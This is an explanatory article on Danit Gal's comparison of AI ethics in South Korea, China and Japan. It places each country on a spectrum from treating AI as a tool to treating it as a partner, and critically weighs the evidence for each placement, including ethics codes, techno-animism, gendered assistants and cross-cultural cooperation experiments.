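# Danit Gal's comparison of AI ethics in China, Japan and South Korea

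## Who Danit Gal is and how the comparison works

Danit Gal is a researcher on the ethics and governance of technology. Gal has compared whether people in China, Japan and South Korea treat artificial intelligence (AI) and robots as tools or as partners with some place in social life. In *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics* (2019), Gal argues that the countries differ in how far they lean each way, and that both views exist within each country. South Korean policy opposes partner-like machines, while popular culture explores the idea. China's ethical guidelines are moving towards the tool view, while local practice includes experiments with physical and even spiritual partnership. Japan's official principles are also moving towards the tool view, but Japanese society actively seeks out and builds partner-like robots.

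It would be easier to compare countries by their AI ethics principles, which are published lists of values, such as fairness, privacy and human dignity, that governments, companies and research bodies ask AI developers and users to follow. *Artificial Intelligence* (Jobin and colleagues, 2019), a survey of such guidelines around the world, listed texts from bodies as different as Deutsche Telekom, Sony and the Université de Montréal. In a foreword to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, Gal put the number of available sets of principles at over 180 and called them "largely repetitive".

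The lists are a poor guide because they repeat the same principles. C4E Journal's *Chapter 22. Perspectives on Ethics of AI*, an annotated reading list for the handbook that contains Gal's chapter, summarizes what Jobin and colleagues found. The documents converge on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but diverge on what those words mean, why they matter, whom they concern and how to put them into practice. Two governments can both endorse "responsibility" and want quite different machines. Gal tries to identify such differences in the chapter.

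### Gal's career and writings

According to BXAI's *Danit Gal*, a profile from a 2018 summer programme where she spoke, Gal began her career researching how terrorists use technology, which led her to the broader question of how technology and society shape each other. She took a master's degree at the University of Oxford's Internet Institute and learned Mandarin there. She was then supposed to do a doctorate in cybersecurity, but she told the interviewer in Costigan (2020), *Four Specialists Describe Their Diverse Approaches to China's AI Development*, that she moved to Beijing instead to attend the Yenching Academy, a graduate college at Peking University.

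The public profiles don't give exact years for Gal's time in Beijing, but she says she turned to AI in 2016. She also advised the iCenter at Tsinghua University, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's page *Danit Gal*. Her two university affiliations led to conversations with Chinese technology companies, including Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba. A fair amount of what she reports about attitudes in her later work comes from talking to the people who build the systems.

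By summer 2018 Gal was a project assistant professor at Keio University's Cyber Civilization Research Center in Tokyo, and she was still there in October 2019. The chapter and a talk she gave at Princeton both date from this period. In the talk's abstract, which is on the Center for Information Technology Policy's site, she says that people and their artifacts have always evolved together and asks how far that can go once the artifacts become autonomous. She describes all three countries there as racing to welcome robots into their homes, whereas in the chapter she emphasizes how they differ.

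By May 2020, Gal had left Keio and was technology adviser to the UN Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, according to the contributor's note in Nesta's essay collection *The AI Powered State*. The OECD's *Danit Gal* describes the UN job as leading the AI work under the Secretary-General's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation. The job ended in December 2020. Gal was also an associate fellow of the Leverhulme Centre, a Cambridge institute that studies the long-run effects of AI, from the Keio years until at least March 2021.

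Alongside these posts, Gal helped lead a more technical project at IEEE, the engineers' association. The project, P7009, developed a standard on fail-safe design, which means building autonomous machines so that a failure does not turn into a disaster. According to its own page (2024), IEEE approved the project in June 2017 and published the standard, as IEEE 7009-2024, in July 2024. Gal was chair of the working group as of May 2020 and vice chair in March 2021; IEEE now lists Kenneth Wallace as chair. The work fits with Gal's complaint to Costigan that putting a wish-list of principles into practice locally is much harder than getting forty-odd people to agree on it.

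The Carnegie Council's *Danit Gal* lists her most recent known roles. It gives the Leverhulme fellowship and a visiting fellowship at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore as current, and the UN post as past. These roles match an author's note of March 2021. The open record contains no post or publication by Gal from 2022 onwards, and the present tense in old profiles is not evidence that she still holds any of these positions.

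Four texts carry the comparison:

- The chapter, subtitled "East Asia", is the main one. Gal dated the draft 7 June 2019 and posted it online that month. The *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, with the chapter at pages 607 to 624, came out in July 2020.
- Costigan's interview appeared in January 2020 on DigiChina, a project on Chinese technology policy. It has the plainest account of the scale.
- The essay "China's Approach to AI Ethics" followed in the Nesta collection in May 2020. In it Gal disputes the Western belief that China has no debate about AI ethics.
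- An article on Japan's part in international AI governance appeared in March 2021, in a special issue of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's journal. The English version is in Ema, Gal and colleagues, *AI Principles to Practice*.

Victoria Heath, a researcher at the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarizes Gal's chapter in detail, going through the documents and examples Gal uses country by country (Heath 2020, *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics*).

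### From Google Maps to Siri

Gal's tool–partner spectrum describes how a society sees AI and robots, ranging from purely functional tools to companions with a place in society. In the interview with Costigan, her example of a pure tool is Google Maps, which people use to get a route without thinking of it as having feelings.

Anthropomorphism means giving human traits to a thing or seeing human traits in it. A designer can give a program a humanlike voice or face to make it easier to approach, and a user can attribute human traits to it unprompted. Gal's spectrum depends on both. Siri, Apple's voice assistant, functions as a tool that runs errands, but its voice and name give it the interface of a partner. Users respond to it as if to a person, to the point that Gal calls it the most sexually harassed "woman" in the world. Gal says she uses a spectrum because of such cases, to understand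 how people behave towards a tool with a partner's interface. She calls the resulting conflict the Anthropomorphized Tools Paradox.

A machine can also move towards the partner end without looking or sounding human. Techno-animism is the view that technological objects can hold a spirit or take part in a spiritual order. Gal traces it to Buddhism and Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion. In the Buddhist version, everything, living or not, including robots, has the nature of the Buddha and so the potential for enlightenment. In Shinto, the spirits of gods and heroes may dwell in objects. Gal's example in the 2021 article in Ema and colleagues is Kiyomori, a humanoid robot that went to a Shinto shrine to pray, alongside the shrine maidens, for its own safety and the industry's success.

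Gal mentions in the same passage that Shinto rites extend to cars, which fits the scale a bit awkwardly. A blessed car is still a possession. A single scale from tool to partner can't distinguish having a place in a spiritual order from being somebody's companion.

### From devices to countries

Siri can be placed on the scale by looking at its design and how its users behave, but a country has no design and its people behave in many different ways. Gal therefore examines three kinds of evidence for each country, which Heath lists as (1) policies and ethical principles, (2) academic thought and local practices, and (3) popular culture.

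Policies and principles are the documents that official bodies have endorsed. One of Gal's South Korean texts, the National Information Society Agency's 2018 ethics guidelines, divides responsibility among users, providers and developers. Gal calls this approach "a human team effort". Because the guidelines assign every duty to people rather than to machines, they count towards the tool end of the comparison.

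The category of academic thought and local practices covers both codes from universities and learned societies and the ways people treat machines. It includes the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's 2017 guidelines, whose last article requires AI to follow the same ethical rules as the organization's human members if it is to become a member, or "quasi-member", of society. It also includes the Buddhist funerals that some owners in Japan have held for broken Aibo, Sony's robot dogs.

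Popular culture includes films, comics and television, such as the Japanese cartoons *Astro Boy* and *Doraemon*. Gal includes it because people who grow up thinking AI will go well, including future policymakers, tend to be more optimistic about it later, as she told Costigan. When she asks people in Japan what inspired them, they keep citing the same religious influences and popular culture. Few say they dream of an AI partner, and most answers are closer to "why not?"

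### How far the method carries

The main strength of this method is that it reveals disagreement within a country, which a comparison of principles alone would miss. The Japanese Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* (2019) contains warnings about over-reliance on AI and the loss of human dignity, so someone who read only that document could reasonably conclude that Japan thinks about AI much as a European government does. Gal cites Takehiro Ohya, a professor at Keio, who described these positions as a way of aligning with Western views of AI's place in society. If Ohya is right, officials wrote the principles partly for foreign readers, and they are a poor guide to how people interact with AI in temples, living rooms and chat apps.

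Ranking the countries is much less reliable. According to Gal, official policy in all three leans towards treating AI as a tool, while culture or everyday practice leans towards treating it as a partner. South Korea and Japan differ in how strong each tendency is, which a selection of documents and examples can't measure. Neither Gal's abstract and interview nor Heath's summary mentions a survey of public attitudes, a coding rule (a fixed instruction for what counts as "tool" or "partner" evidence) or a method for weighing conflicting evidence, such as a ministry document against a television drama. Heath does report that South Koreans appear more comfortable with functional robots, but gives no figures.

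China's place on the spectrum depends on how the evidence is weighted. Gal told Costigan that China is in the middle, while Heath's summary puts its overall perception nearer the tool end and similar to South Korea's, especially among government and companies. Both readings are defensible. The choice between them depends on how much weight to give a robot monk with over a million social media followers relative to a committee drafting guidelines, and Gal's readers have no rule for deciding that.

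Gal likes vivid examples, but some are weak evidence for the comparison. The 2021 article reports that more than 3,700 people in Japan sought marriage certificates for their union with Miku, a holographic virtual assistant, and describes this as a "pinnacle" of cultural integration. That is about three in every hundred thousand of Japan's roughly 126 million people, so this remarkable example reveals almost nothing about everyone else. The robot love stories appear in South Korean, Chinese and Japanese productions, and Gal told Costigan that the West makes them too, so their existence alone can't distinguish one country from another.

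The three kinds of evidence are also less separate than they look. The reading list from the C4E Journal includes a 2018 article by M. Kovacic on how Japanese companies and government are shaping a national robot culture, with robot "lineages" and an official-sounding history. To the extent that ministries and manufacturers made the culture, it is not independent evidence of what the public thinks.

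Each country's placement on the scale from tool to partner should be testable. The clearest test would ask representative samples in all three countries the same questions, such as whether they would keep a companion robot or tell a chatbot about a private trouble. If South Koreans answered much as the Japanese did, South Korea's place at the tool end would describe its ministries but not its people. Data on use would help as well. If most Japanese owners treated their robots like any other appliance, Japan's place at the partner end would be doubtful, even if temples held many funerals for robots. Any claim that the region is distinctive also needs a comparison group outside it.

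The surveys on the handbook's reading list don't show which way people see AI. Cui and Wu (2021) found that Chinese people who consume more Chinese media generally view AI more positively, though newspapers were an exception. Ghotbi and colleagues (2021) asked students at an international university in Japan about the ethics of AI and found that unemployment was their biggest worry. Each survey covers one country, and a person could favour AI, or fear losing their job to it, while seeing it either way.

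Policy evidence is easier to check because the documents are public. In 2017 Tokyo's Shibuya ward gave local residency status to Shibuya Mirai, a chatbot modelled on a seven-year-old boy. If South Korean authorities began giving chatbots residency too, that would be evidence against the idea that their policy firmly treats AI as a tool.

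## South Korea, China and Japan on the spectrum

Gal puts South Korea at the tool end of the spectrum, Japan at the partner end and China somewhere between them. All three placements are debatable, partly because Gal doesn't weigh the evidence in the same way for each country. Gal places South Korea according to its official documents, even though its television dramas fit the partner end better. For Japan, Gal gives more weight to temples, cartoons and robot makers than to official documents.

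### South Korea

According to Heath's summary of Gal's chapter, Gal places South Korea where it is on the spectrum because the country sets humans clearly above machines and prefers functional robots.

The policy evidence goes back to March 2007, when South Korea drafted a national Robot Ethics Charter, according to *The Threat of AI and Our Response* (Hwang and Park, 2020). The National Information Society Agency, a government body, based its 2018 guidelines on a later version of that charter. The guidelines make users responsible for regulating their use of AI, providers for assessing the harm it may do to society, and developers for removing bias and discriminatory features. The agency also wants AI without "antisocial" characteristics, which roughly means characteristics that damage human relationships or social values.

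Hwang and Park's study is a partial check on Gal's reading. They sorted the contents of seven South Korean ethics charters under three headings: protecting social values, controlling AI and fostering digital citizenship. None of these headings is about living with machines as companions. This supports Gal, since Hwang and Park weren't checking whether the charters treat AI as a tool or a partner. But they were checking how well the charters addressed a list of threats, such as lethal weapons and job losses, so they could easily have missed passages about friendly robots.

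The Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), a leading research university, went further and wrote rules for the machine itself. In February 2018 it opened a centre with the defence company Hanwha Systems to develop AI for weapons. Jun (2018) reported in *KAIST launches ethics subcommittee on AI* that more than 50 researchers from around the world threatened a boycott. They called it off in April, after KAIST's president wrote that the university had no intention of developing "killer robots".

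KAIST's code of ethics for AI was a response to these protests. Its third principle is that "AI shall follow both explicit and implicit human intention". Under an attached note, an AI dealing with several people should follow the person with the highest priority or the closest relationship.

Gal objects that the KAIST rule could reinforce existing power structures and discrimination, and that it conflicts with developers' duty to remove bias under the 2018 national guidelines. For example, if a household robot gives the grandfather the highest priority and he tells it to serve his grandsons before his granddaughters, the KAIST rule favours obeying him even though the guidelines favour refusal.

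This is a good objection, though it doesn't show that ranking people is always wrong. Any machine that serves several people needs some way to handle conflicting orders, and a hospital would want its robots to put a surgeon's orders ahead of a visitor's. Limiting what the top-ranked person may order would address most of Gal's worry.

The KAIST rule is also a bit odd as evidence for the tool end of the spectrum. It requires a machine to identify who is closest to it and to act on unspoken intentions, so the machine has to read people well. KAIST had a research group working on technology to infer emotions and hold conversations accordingly. The machine the rule describes is obedient, but it is more like a human servant than a tool such as Google Maps. KAIST had also just faced a boycott over weapons, which gave it a strong reason to promise obedient machines, whatever South Koreans in general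 think of robots.

Gal told Costigan that South Korea's strong Confucian heritage gives people a clear idea of where they belong. A rule that ranks people by priority and relationship fits that heritage. But Confucianism alone can't explain South Korea's position on the spectrum, because it began in China, which Gal places elsewhere.

South Korean dramas often challenge the hierarchy by casting robots as family members, friends and lovers. Some people worry that viewers who get used to such robots will value human relationships less. Gal connects this worry with the agency's warning about antisocial AI. Heath's summary attributes South Koreans' preference for functional robots to the greater control they keep over these robots.

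Current South Korean law fits Gal's reading that policy was moving towards the tool end of the spectrum. The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is the basis for non-binding national principles, the government's *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026) ("AI Ethics Principles of the Republic of Korea"). Under these principles, providers should give people a way to check, restrict or stop an AI where necessary. Users should treat AI as support for their own judgement and shouldn't shift their responsibilities onto it. The principles acknowledge that people now use AI for more than a tool that follows instructions could do, but they still keep humans in charge of it.

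### China

On the official side, Gal looks at the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, a learned society where Xiaoping Chen leads work on ethical guidelines. Its members have started to consider the problems of an intelligent tool that has the characteristics of a desirable partner. This concern leans towards the tool view, because a partner-like design is mainly a problem for people who think the machine should remain a tool.

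Gal also cites Robin Li, chief executive of the search company Baidu. At a government-run event in 2019, Li called for China to share "Chinese wisdom", including the government's twelve "core socialist values", with the international debate on AI ethics. A national textbook on engineering ethics expresses similar values, putting responsibility before freedom, obligation before rights, the group before the individual and harmony before conflict.

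It's hard to place China on the spectrum from this evidence. The textbook's priorities concern what people owe one another, and someone who puts the group before the individual could count robots as either members of the group or its equipment. Li's speech is better evidence that Chinese companies want a say in global AI ethics than of China's place on the spectrum.

The clearest partner view comes from Yi Zeng, a professor who led the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles. Harmony (和) is a Chinese philosophical ideal of different beings or principles developing together without conflict. Zeng applies this ideal to humans and AI, arguing that they should treat each other with respect, empathy and altruism. Zeng's principles also include privacy for AI and no human bias against it. Privacy rules normally protect people from machines, and granting privacy to a tool makes little sense.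 Gal also discusses Hanniman Huang's proposal to treat AI and robots as a new species that eventually becomes part of human society.

Some Chinese researchers told Gal that they want to build conscious AI because they think AI without consciousness is more dangerous, since it wouldn't care about humans. They therefore see partnership as a safety measure, whereas KAIST's safety measure was obedience. Plenty of conscious beings don't care about humans either, which is an obvious gap in the argument. Still, it shows that people can see AI as a partner without being sentimental about robots.

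Gal's best-known Chinese example is Xian'er, a robot monk at Longquan Monastery in Beijing that talks with visitors about Buddhism. On the podcast ChinaEconTalk, Gal described asking Xian'er who its master was. It answered, "The data is my master." The monks were alarmed and insisted that the data came from them. Their reaction makes Xian'er a less straightforward example of spiritual partnership than it first appears, because visitors may treat the robot as a religious companion while the monks see themselves as the source of its words.

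Chinese films have shown robots as love interests since the 1990s, from *Funny Robot Talk* (1996) to *Robot Boyfriend* (2017), and many users of the chatbot XiaoIce see it as a friend or lover.

Gal's interview puts China in the middle of the spectrum, while Heath's summary puts it nearer the tool end. The two are consistent if "the middle" is an average, with officials and companies near the tool end and Zeng and Huang well towards the partner end. Few people would need to hold the view in between. A single position for China hides this disagreement, which is more informative than the average. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI are in line with the official view because they put duties on the companies that provide the service, which fits Gal's reading of where policy was heading.

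### Japan

Gal places Japan at the partner end of the spectrum because its academic thought, everyday practice and popular culture together favour partnership unusually strongly, though official policy is harder to classify.

Society 5.0, which Japan's government introduced in January 2016, is a vision of a society that lives and develops together with AI and robots. The government plans to build these technologies into core infrastructure so that they can respond to people's needs and eventually anticipate them. Heath's summary compares this to online advertising, which offers people things before they ask for them.

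The Japanese government's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* followed in 2019. According to the document, Japan must redesign its social systems, industry and governance to become an "AI-Ready Society". The principles are based on human dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. CSIS's *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation* points out that the aim is to achieve these values through AI rather than to protect them by restricting it.

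Gal takes this as strong political support for integrating AI into society as more than infrastructure. The evidence that the support goes beyond infrastructure is thin, because a government can plan to reorganize a whole society around AI and still see it as a tool. Countries rebuilt their cities around cars and electricity without seeing either as a companion, and South Korean officials now think about AI in much the same way. Choi Woo-seok of the science ministry said in August 2026 that the country's new ethics principles treat AI as essential infrastructure, according to Money Today's *Draft of AI Ethics Principles Released* (2026).

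There are also doubts about how seriously to take the principles. Ohya saw their warning against overdependence on AI as a way to align with Western views. *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan*, a study based on official documents from 2014 to 2023 and interviews with three committee members, is harsher. It argues that Japan's official AI ethics supports the government's utopian plans for technology, and that the progressive language hides a conservative approach that reproduces inequality and discrimination. Three interviews are not many, but the argument rests mainly on the documents.

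*The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Ethical Guidelines* (2017) is JSAI's code for AI researchers. The first eight articles apply to JSAI's human members and require them, among other things, to acknowledge their responsibility for keeping AI under control. Article 9 requires AI to follow the same rules if it is to join society.

Gal reads this as giving AI a chance to become a member. It could equally be a way of keeping AI out, because the requirements are demanding. An AI would have to be fair, learn from the public's views and strive for self-improvement. On either reading, the text presents membership as at least conceivable.

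The contrast with KAIST is the sharpest in the comparison. KAIST's code requires AI to follow a person's intentions, while JSAI's would hold AI to the same ethical rules as people. The robot whose owner tells it to favour his grandsons would obey under KAIST's third principle but fail JSAI's test of fairness. Researchers wrote both codes, so neither is much evidence of what the public thinks.

Among works of popular culture, Gal gives most weight to *Astro Boy* (1952) and *Doraemon* (1969). Both feature friendly robots, and both inspired people who later developed real ones. Doraemon became Japan's official anime ambassador in 2008. SoftBank later marketed its humanoid robot Pepper as a friend, sibling, entertainer, caretaker and potential love interest. This marketing suggests what SoftBank thought would sell, which is some evidence about its customers.

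Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 encourages the development and use of AI and has no penalties for companies. NBR's *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* describes the wider strategy as voluntary guidance combined with changes to sector-specific laws. This is compatible with Gal's claim that policy was moving towards the tool end, but it's weak support, because a country that expected robots to become people's friends might well pass the same law.

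### Buddhist and Shinto techno-animism

Gal explains Japan's openness to robots partly through techno-animism. The Buddhist and Shinto versions work differently.

In the Buddhist version, a robot has the potential for enlightenment for the same reason a dog or a stone does, so it doesn't need a human face or an owner. Some robots in Japan now have a role in performing Buddhist rituals. Gal's 2021 article in Ema and colleagues mentions Mindar, an android that gives sermons at a temple in Kyoto, and Pepper, which can perform funeral rites. Buddhist funerals are also held for the Aibo dogs.

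In the Shinto version, the spirit that dwells in an object may give it humanlike traits, spiritual importance and sometimes mystical properties. A robot matters because of the spirit in it rather than a potential it shares with everything else. Gal argues that this makes it easier to bring manufactured objects into human society.

Neither belief makes a robot a partner in the ordinary sense. One of Gal's own sources, an article by Naho Kitano, suggests that animism can be a way of respecting tools. In Kitano's argument, as summarized by Wright (2021) in *Animism, Rinri, Modernization; the Base of Japanese Robotics*, a tool gets its soul through contact with a person. Owners traditionally inscribed their tools with their name and the date of first use, and people still take broken tools to a temple to be burned instead of throwing them away. The soul ties the tool to its owner but doesn't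 give it a point of view of its own.

This is a problem for Gal's placement of Japan. If a thing gets its soul by being somebody's tool, a funeral for a robot dog could show respect for a good tool. Some Aibo owners surely do grieve for a companion, but we can't tell which ones from the ceremony alone.

Buddhism also doesn't explain why Gal places Japan and China differently, since Gal told Costigan that both have a long Buddhist heritage and robot monks. Shinto, the cartoons or the economy could explain the difference. Gal accepts that no single factor explains Japan's position, and argues that religion, culture, society, politics and economics explain it together. That is plausible, but it is very hard to tell from one country how much each of the five causes matters.

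### Doubts about the cultural explanation

Some researchers think foreigners are too quick to explain Japanese robots by Japanese values. In *Assessing the Japanese Turn in AI and Robot Ethics*, Galanos and Reisel (2020) criticize Western scholars for importing sets of "Japanese" ethics without examining their meaning or value. They draw on an ethnographic study of a debate between Western and Japanese people about Aibo. They see the trend as part of a long history in which Westerners have admired Japanese values and sometimes misunderstood them, and they call for more empirical research.

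Gal has worked in Tokyo and talked to the people who build the technology, so this criticism applies less to Gal than to a scholar who has only read about Japan. But the 2021 article relies on the *Japan Times* for Mindar, Reuters for Pepper's funeral rites, NHK's English service for the Aibo funerals and Microsoft's publicity for two chatbots. English-language media have an obvious reason to prefer stories about robot priests to stories about robot vacuum cleaners, so a picture of Japan based on their coverage probably overstates how common robot priests are.

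The same robot can also change places on the spectrum within minutes, another difficulty raised by the anthropologist Fabio Gygi's work. An Aibo can be treated as a pet at home and as a machine when it is being repaired. Tamura's *From Interiority to Interaction* retells one of Gygi's examples, in which an Aibo at a community meeting walked up to a paper screen, stopped, looked around and then tore straight through it. Its developers might have blamed a faulty sensor, but its owner, who rushed over to rescue it, put the damage down to the dog's mischievous personality.

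Gygi also distinguishes *inochi* (life) from *kokoro* (heart or mind). People may not think a robot is alive, but it can acquire *kokoro* through repeated interaction with them, much as Kitano's tools get their souls through use. In both cases, the object's status follows from its relationship with people. If that is right, whether Japanese people see a robot as a partner may depend on their relationship with that particular robot.

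Robots for elderly care suggest an explanation that has little to do with religion. Japan's population is ageing and shrinking, and Gal notes that robots could fill in for missing workers and reduce the need for immigration, which is contentious there. This is a reason to want robots as tools, but Tamura argues that care robots are effective only if they can imitate social give and take, which creates a sense of kinship with elderly users. A care home could therefore buy a robot to cover a staff shortage and find that it works best as a companion.

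The South Korean government has similar hopes. *An Introduction to Robots and Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* finds that both governments routinely describe these technologies in utopian terms, and that the technologies have fewer prominent critics there than in Europe or the United States. In the preface to South Korea's 2019 AI strategy, President Moon wrote that AI would help with public health in an ageing society and with the welfare of older people living alone. An older person living alone may want company as much as help with the housework. If ageing matters more than religion, South Korea should move towards the partner end of the spectrum as its population gets older, even if its officials keep writing guidelines that treat AI as a tool.

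## The harms of making tools seem human

Gal finds that in all three countries, designers make tools seem human so that people will use them, and users then stop treating them as tools. Gal calls this the Anthropomorphized Tools Paradox. A care robot that works best once its users feel close to it is a mild case. Gal discusses the paradox together with female objectification, meaning the design of AI and robots as compliant women or girls and their treatment as such. Gal's abstract classes both problems as "antisocial" development, a term from the South Korean guidelines, while Heath's summary lists antisocial development as a third problem.

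The index of Dubber, Pasquale and Das's *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* (2020) lists the chapter's closing discussion on only two pages, 622 and 623. Much of the argument therefore depends on the examples Gal gives earlier in the chapter.

### How the paradox arises

Gal's abstract names the paradox without defining it, but the remarks about Siri in the interview with Costigan are enough to reconstruct it. It starts when a designer gives a functional program a voice, a name or a face, usually for innocent reasons. *Seeing our reflection in the AI mirror*, an article from the Swiss technical university EPFL, explains that Amazon's Alexa has a warm voice and a human name because these make it easy and pleasant to use, and people adopt intuitive systems more readily.

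Users respond to a tool's human traits as they would to a person, but tools and partners call for different behaviour. People owe a partner some consideration, while a tool's owner can interrupt it, insult it or throw it away. The voice that makes Siri a better tool also leads people to treat it as a woman, so a designer can't easily keep one effect and drop the other.

"Paradox" is a strong word, because the roles of tool and partner often don't conflict. Someone can thank a smart speaker and still unplug it. The conflict matters when people treat a device as a partner in ways that hurt them or others, for example by giving up evenings with friends or telling it things they wouldn't want its manufacturer to know.

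### Gatebox's hologram wife

Hikari Azuma, a character that the Japanese company Vinclu modelled on a young woman, appears as a hologram in a home device called Gatebox. The device has a microphone and a camera, holds conversations, and passes on information from the internet and other devices. An ordinary smart speaker could do most of this.

The company's marketing called Hikari "The Comforting Bride" and promised a character that would develop over time and help its owner relax after a hard day. In *Social Robots as the Bride?*, Liu analysed how the character looks and how owners can interact with it, and found a stereotyped "ideal bride" who is cute, sexy, comforting, good at housework and subordinate to a husband who is more like a master. Liu didn't study buyers, so we can't know from the paper how many wanted a wife and how many wanted a novelty.

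The best evidence of how users respond to such products concerns another holographic assistant, Miku. Gal's article in Ema and colleagues reports that people sought marriage certificates with Miku. Some of them were presumably joking, but people don't seek marriage certificates with ordinary tools, even as a joke.

According to Heath's summary, Gal calls Hikari a "rare edge case" in which the designers intended both the human traits and the objectification. This makes it a slightly odd example of the paradox, because the confusion between assistant and wife is Hikari's selling point. The sexual harassment of Siri is an unintended side effect of making an assistant easy to talk to.

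The most direct harm is objectification, since Gatebox presents a wife as somebody who does the housework and never wants anything for herself. Owners may also make less effort to find human company. Gal links Gatebox's popularity to loneliness in Japan, so this harm would fall on people who are already lonely. We would need evidence about owners' behavior, not just the product's design, to know whether they withdraw from other people.

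Owners also depend on the manufacturer. Cann reports in *What America Could Learn From Asia's Robot Revolution* that SoftBank stopped producing Pepper in 2020 amid layoffs and financial restructuring. Somebody who thinks of a robot as a spouse is worse off when it is discontinued than the owner of a discontinued toaster, who can buy another brand.

### Robot girls and robot boys

Gal advised Costigan's readers to watch the gender dynamics of AI. Gal said that every man gets a robot girl but not every woman gets a robot boy, so humanizing AI makes it "inherently unequal".

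Microsoft's chatbots fit the remark well. The company modelled XiaoIce, the Chinese chatbot that many users see as a friend or lover, on a teenage girl. According to Heath's summary, XiaoIce has over 660 million users. Microsoft modelled Rinna, its Japanese counterpart, on a schoolgirl, and Rinna became a celebrity for its conversation. The company also made a boy, Shibuya Mirai, whose job was to help residents with local services. Three chatbots are a small sample, but the division of labour between the girls and the boy is striking. Users falling for characters modelled on schoolgirls also raises a worry about attitudes to minors as well as to women.

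Fiction is more balanced between male and female robots than products are. The Japanese series *Absolute Boyfriend* (2008) was remade in several Asian countries, and China produced *Robot Boyfriend* in 2017. Robot boyfriends evidently have an audience, so a lack of interest among women is a poor explanation for the gap in products.

In *Robo sapiens japanicus* (2018), Jennifer Robertson analysed press releases and promotional videos and concluded, according to the C4E Journal's reading list, that companies in Japan imagine robots in ways that reinforce conventional gender roles. If so, a female home assistant is part of a wider pattern.

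Some experimental evidence suggests that how an AI is labelled affects how people treat it. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi and colleagues (2025) had 402 people play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying a cooperative partner but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. They labelled the partners as human or AI and gave them different genders. Players exploited AI partners labelled female more than they exploited women, and distrusted AI partners labelled male more than they distrusted men. These effects are notable because a label in a one-off game is a far weaker cue than a voice and a body.

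### Why Gal calls both problems antisocial

In the abstract, Gal calls it "clear" that both problems are antisocial, meaning they damage human relationships or social values. This is clearer for objectification than for the paradox.

A product that presents women as servants conflicts with the value of equality whatever its users go on to do, so this objection to Gatebox doesn't require a study of its owners. The claim about relationships, by contrast, depends on people carrying habits over from machines to other people. Someone who gets used to a companion that never disagrees might become less patient with a real partner, or stop looking for one.

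Yam, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots*, raise the same worry about sex robots. They suggest that users might become more selfish, because they get less practice at compromise, and might objectify future partners, human or robot. They present this as a risk, not a finding. The opposite is also conceivable, since a shy person might find it easier to talk to people after practising on a chatbot.

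Sexism and the worry about relationships overlap in products like Hikari, but a designer could fix one problem without fixing the other. An article in the New Statesman describes Gabriel2052, a robot boyfriend whose maker wanted an interesting and somewhat unpredictable conversationalist instead of a compliant body. According to the article, a partner built to match someone's ideal still fulfils all of their desires, which is a poor way to encourage them to meet others.

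The paradox seems too broad to be antisocial in every case. A friendly voice that helps an elderly person phone her daughter makes a tool seem human, but it also strengthens a relationship. Gal's classification works better for designs that encourage people to prefer the machine.

### Guilt towards machines in Japan and the United States

If Gal is right about Japan, people there should treat machines more like people than people elsewhere do. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), tested this with games played for small sums of real money. They compared 600 people in Japan with 604 Americans from an earlier study. Each person played a single round of one game, with either a human or an AI. The AI cooperated at the same rate as the human players had.

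One game was the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the other, the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player gets nothing. The second player knows that the first player has cooperated, so taking the 100 points is plain exploitation. The table gives the share of players who cooperated.

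| Game | Japan, with a human | Japan, with an AI | US, with a human | US, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

Americans were much more willing to exploit the AI than a person. Those who exploited a cooperative AI reported average guilt of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 2.5 in Japan.

Karpus and colleagues go too far in concluding that the exploitation of cooperative AI is "absent" in Japan. Japanese second players cooperated ten percentage points less with the AI than with humans, and fewer than a hundred decisions in each group are too few to rule out a real difference. It is safer to conclude that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States, which the pooled data support.

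This is better evidence for Gal's view of Japan than a robot funeral, because it measures what ordinary people do when being kind means giving something up. But it doesn't establish partnership, since players met the AI only once and it had no face or voice. The instructions also described the AI as being developed to care about outcomes much as humans do, which may have encouraged players to treat it like a person. And because the experiment had no Chinese or South Korean players, it can't show whether Japan differs from its neighbours.

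Surveys of attitudes are much less consistent. Yam and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which Germans liked and trusted social robots less than Chinese and Korean participants did. They also cite a 2009 study in which Japanese and American participants both preferred humans to robots, and a 2014 study in which Japanese and European participants had similar attitudes and levels of fear. Karpus and colleagues discuss a review of 50 studies, which found that people in Japan and Korea encounter robots more often but view them less positively than people in several Western countries, possibly because their expectations are more realistic.

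These results can all be true, because liking robots is different from treating them as partners. People can feel guilty about how they treat someone they don't much like, as many do with relatives.

### South Koreans who want social robots

The figure hardest to reconcile with Gal's spectrum comes from South Korea. Cann quotes a study in which 92 per cent of Korean participants believed robots should have social roles, while 53 per cent of Americans saw robots as tools. The figures almost certainly come from *Culturally Variable Preferences for Robot Design and Use* (2014), for which Lee and Šabanović surveyed 73 people in South Korea, 46 in Turkey and 99 in the United States online.

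Taken at face value, this puts South Koreans nearer the partner end than Americans, but it can be reconciled with Gal's placement. The Koreans in the study also preferred robots as assistants more than the other two groups did, and an assistant can have a social role without being a friend, as a hotel receptionist does. On this reading, South Koreans want robots that deal politely with people and remain subordinate to them, which is close to the hierarchy Gal describes.

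That makes the placement defensible but weakens the spectrum, because "functional" and "social" are then no longer opposites. An online survey of 73 people, taken before modern chatbots existed, is also weak evidence about a whole country today. Still, it's a reason to read South Korea's place at the tool end as a description of its official documents.

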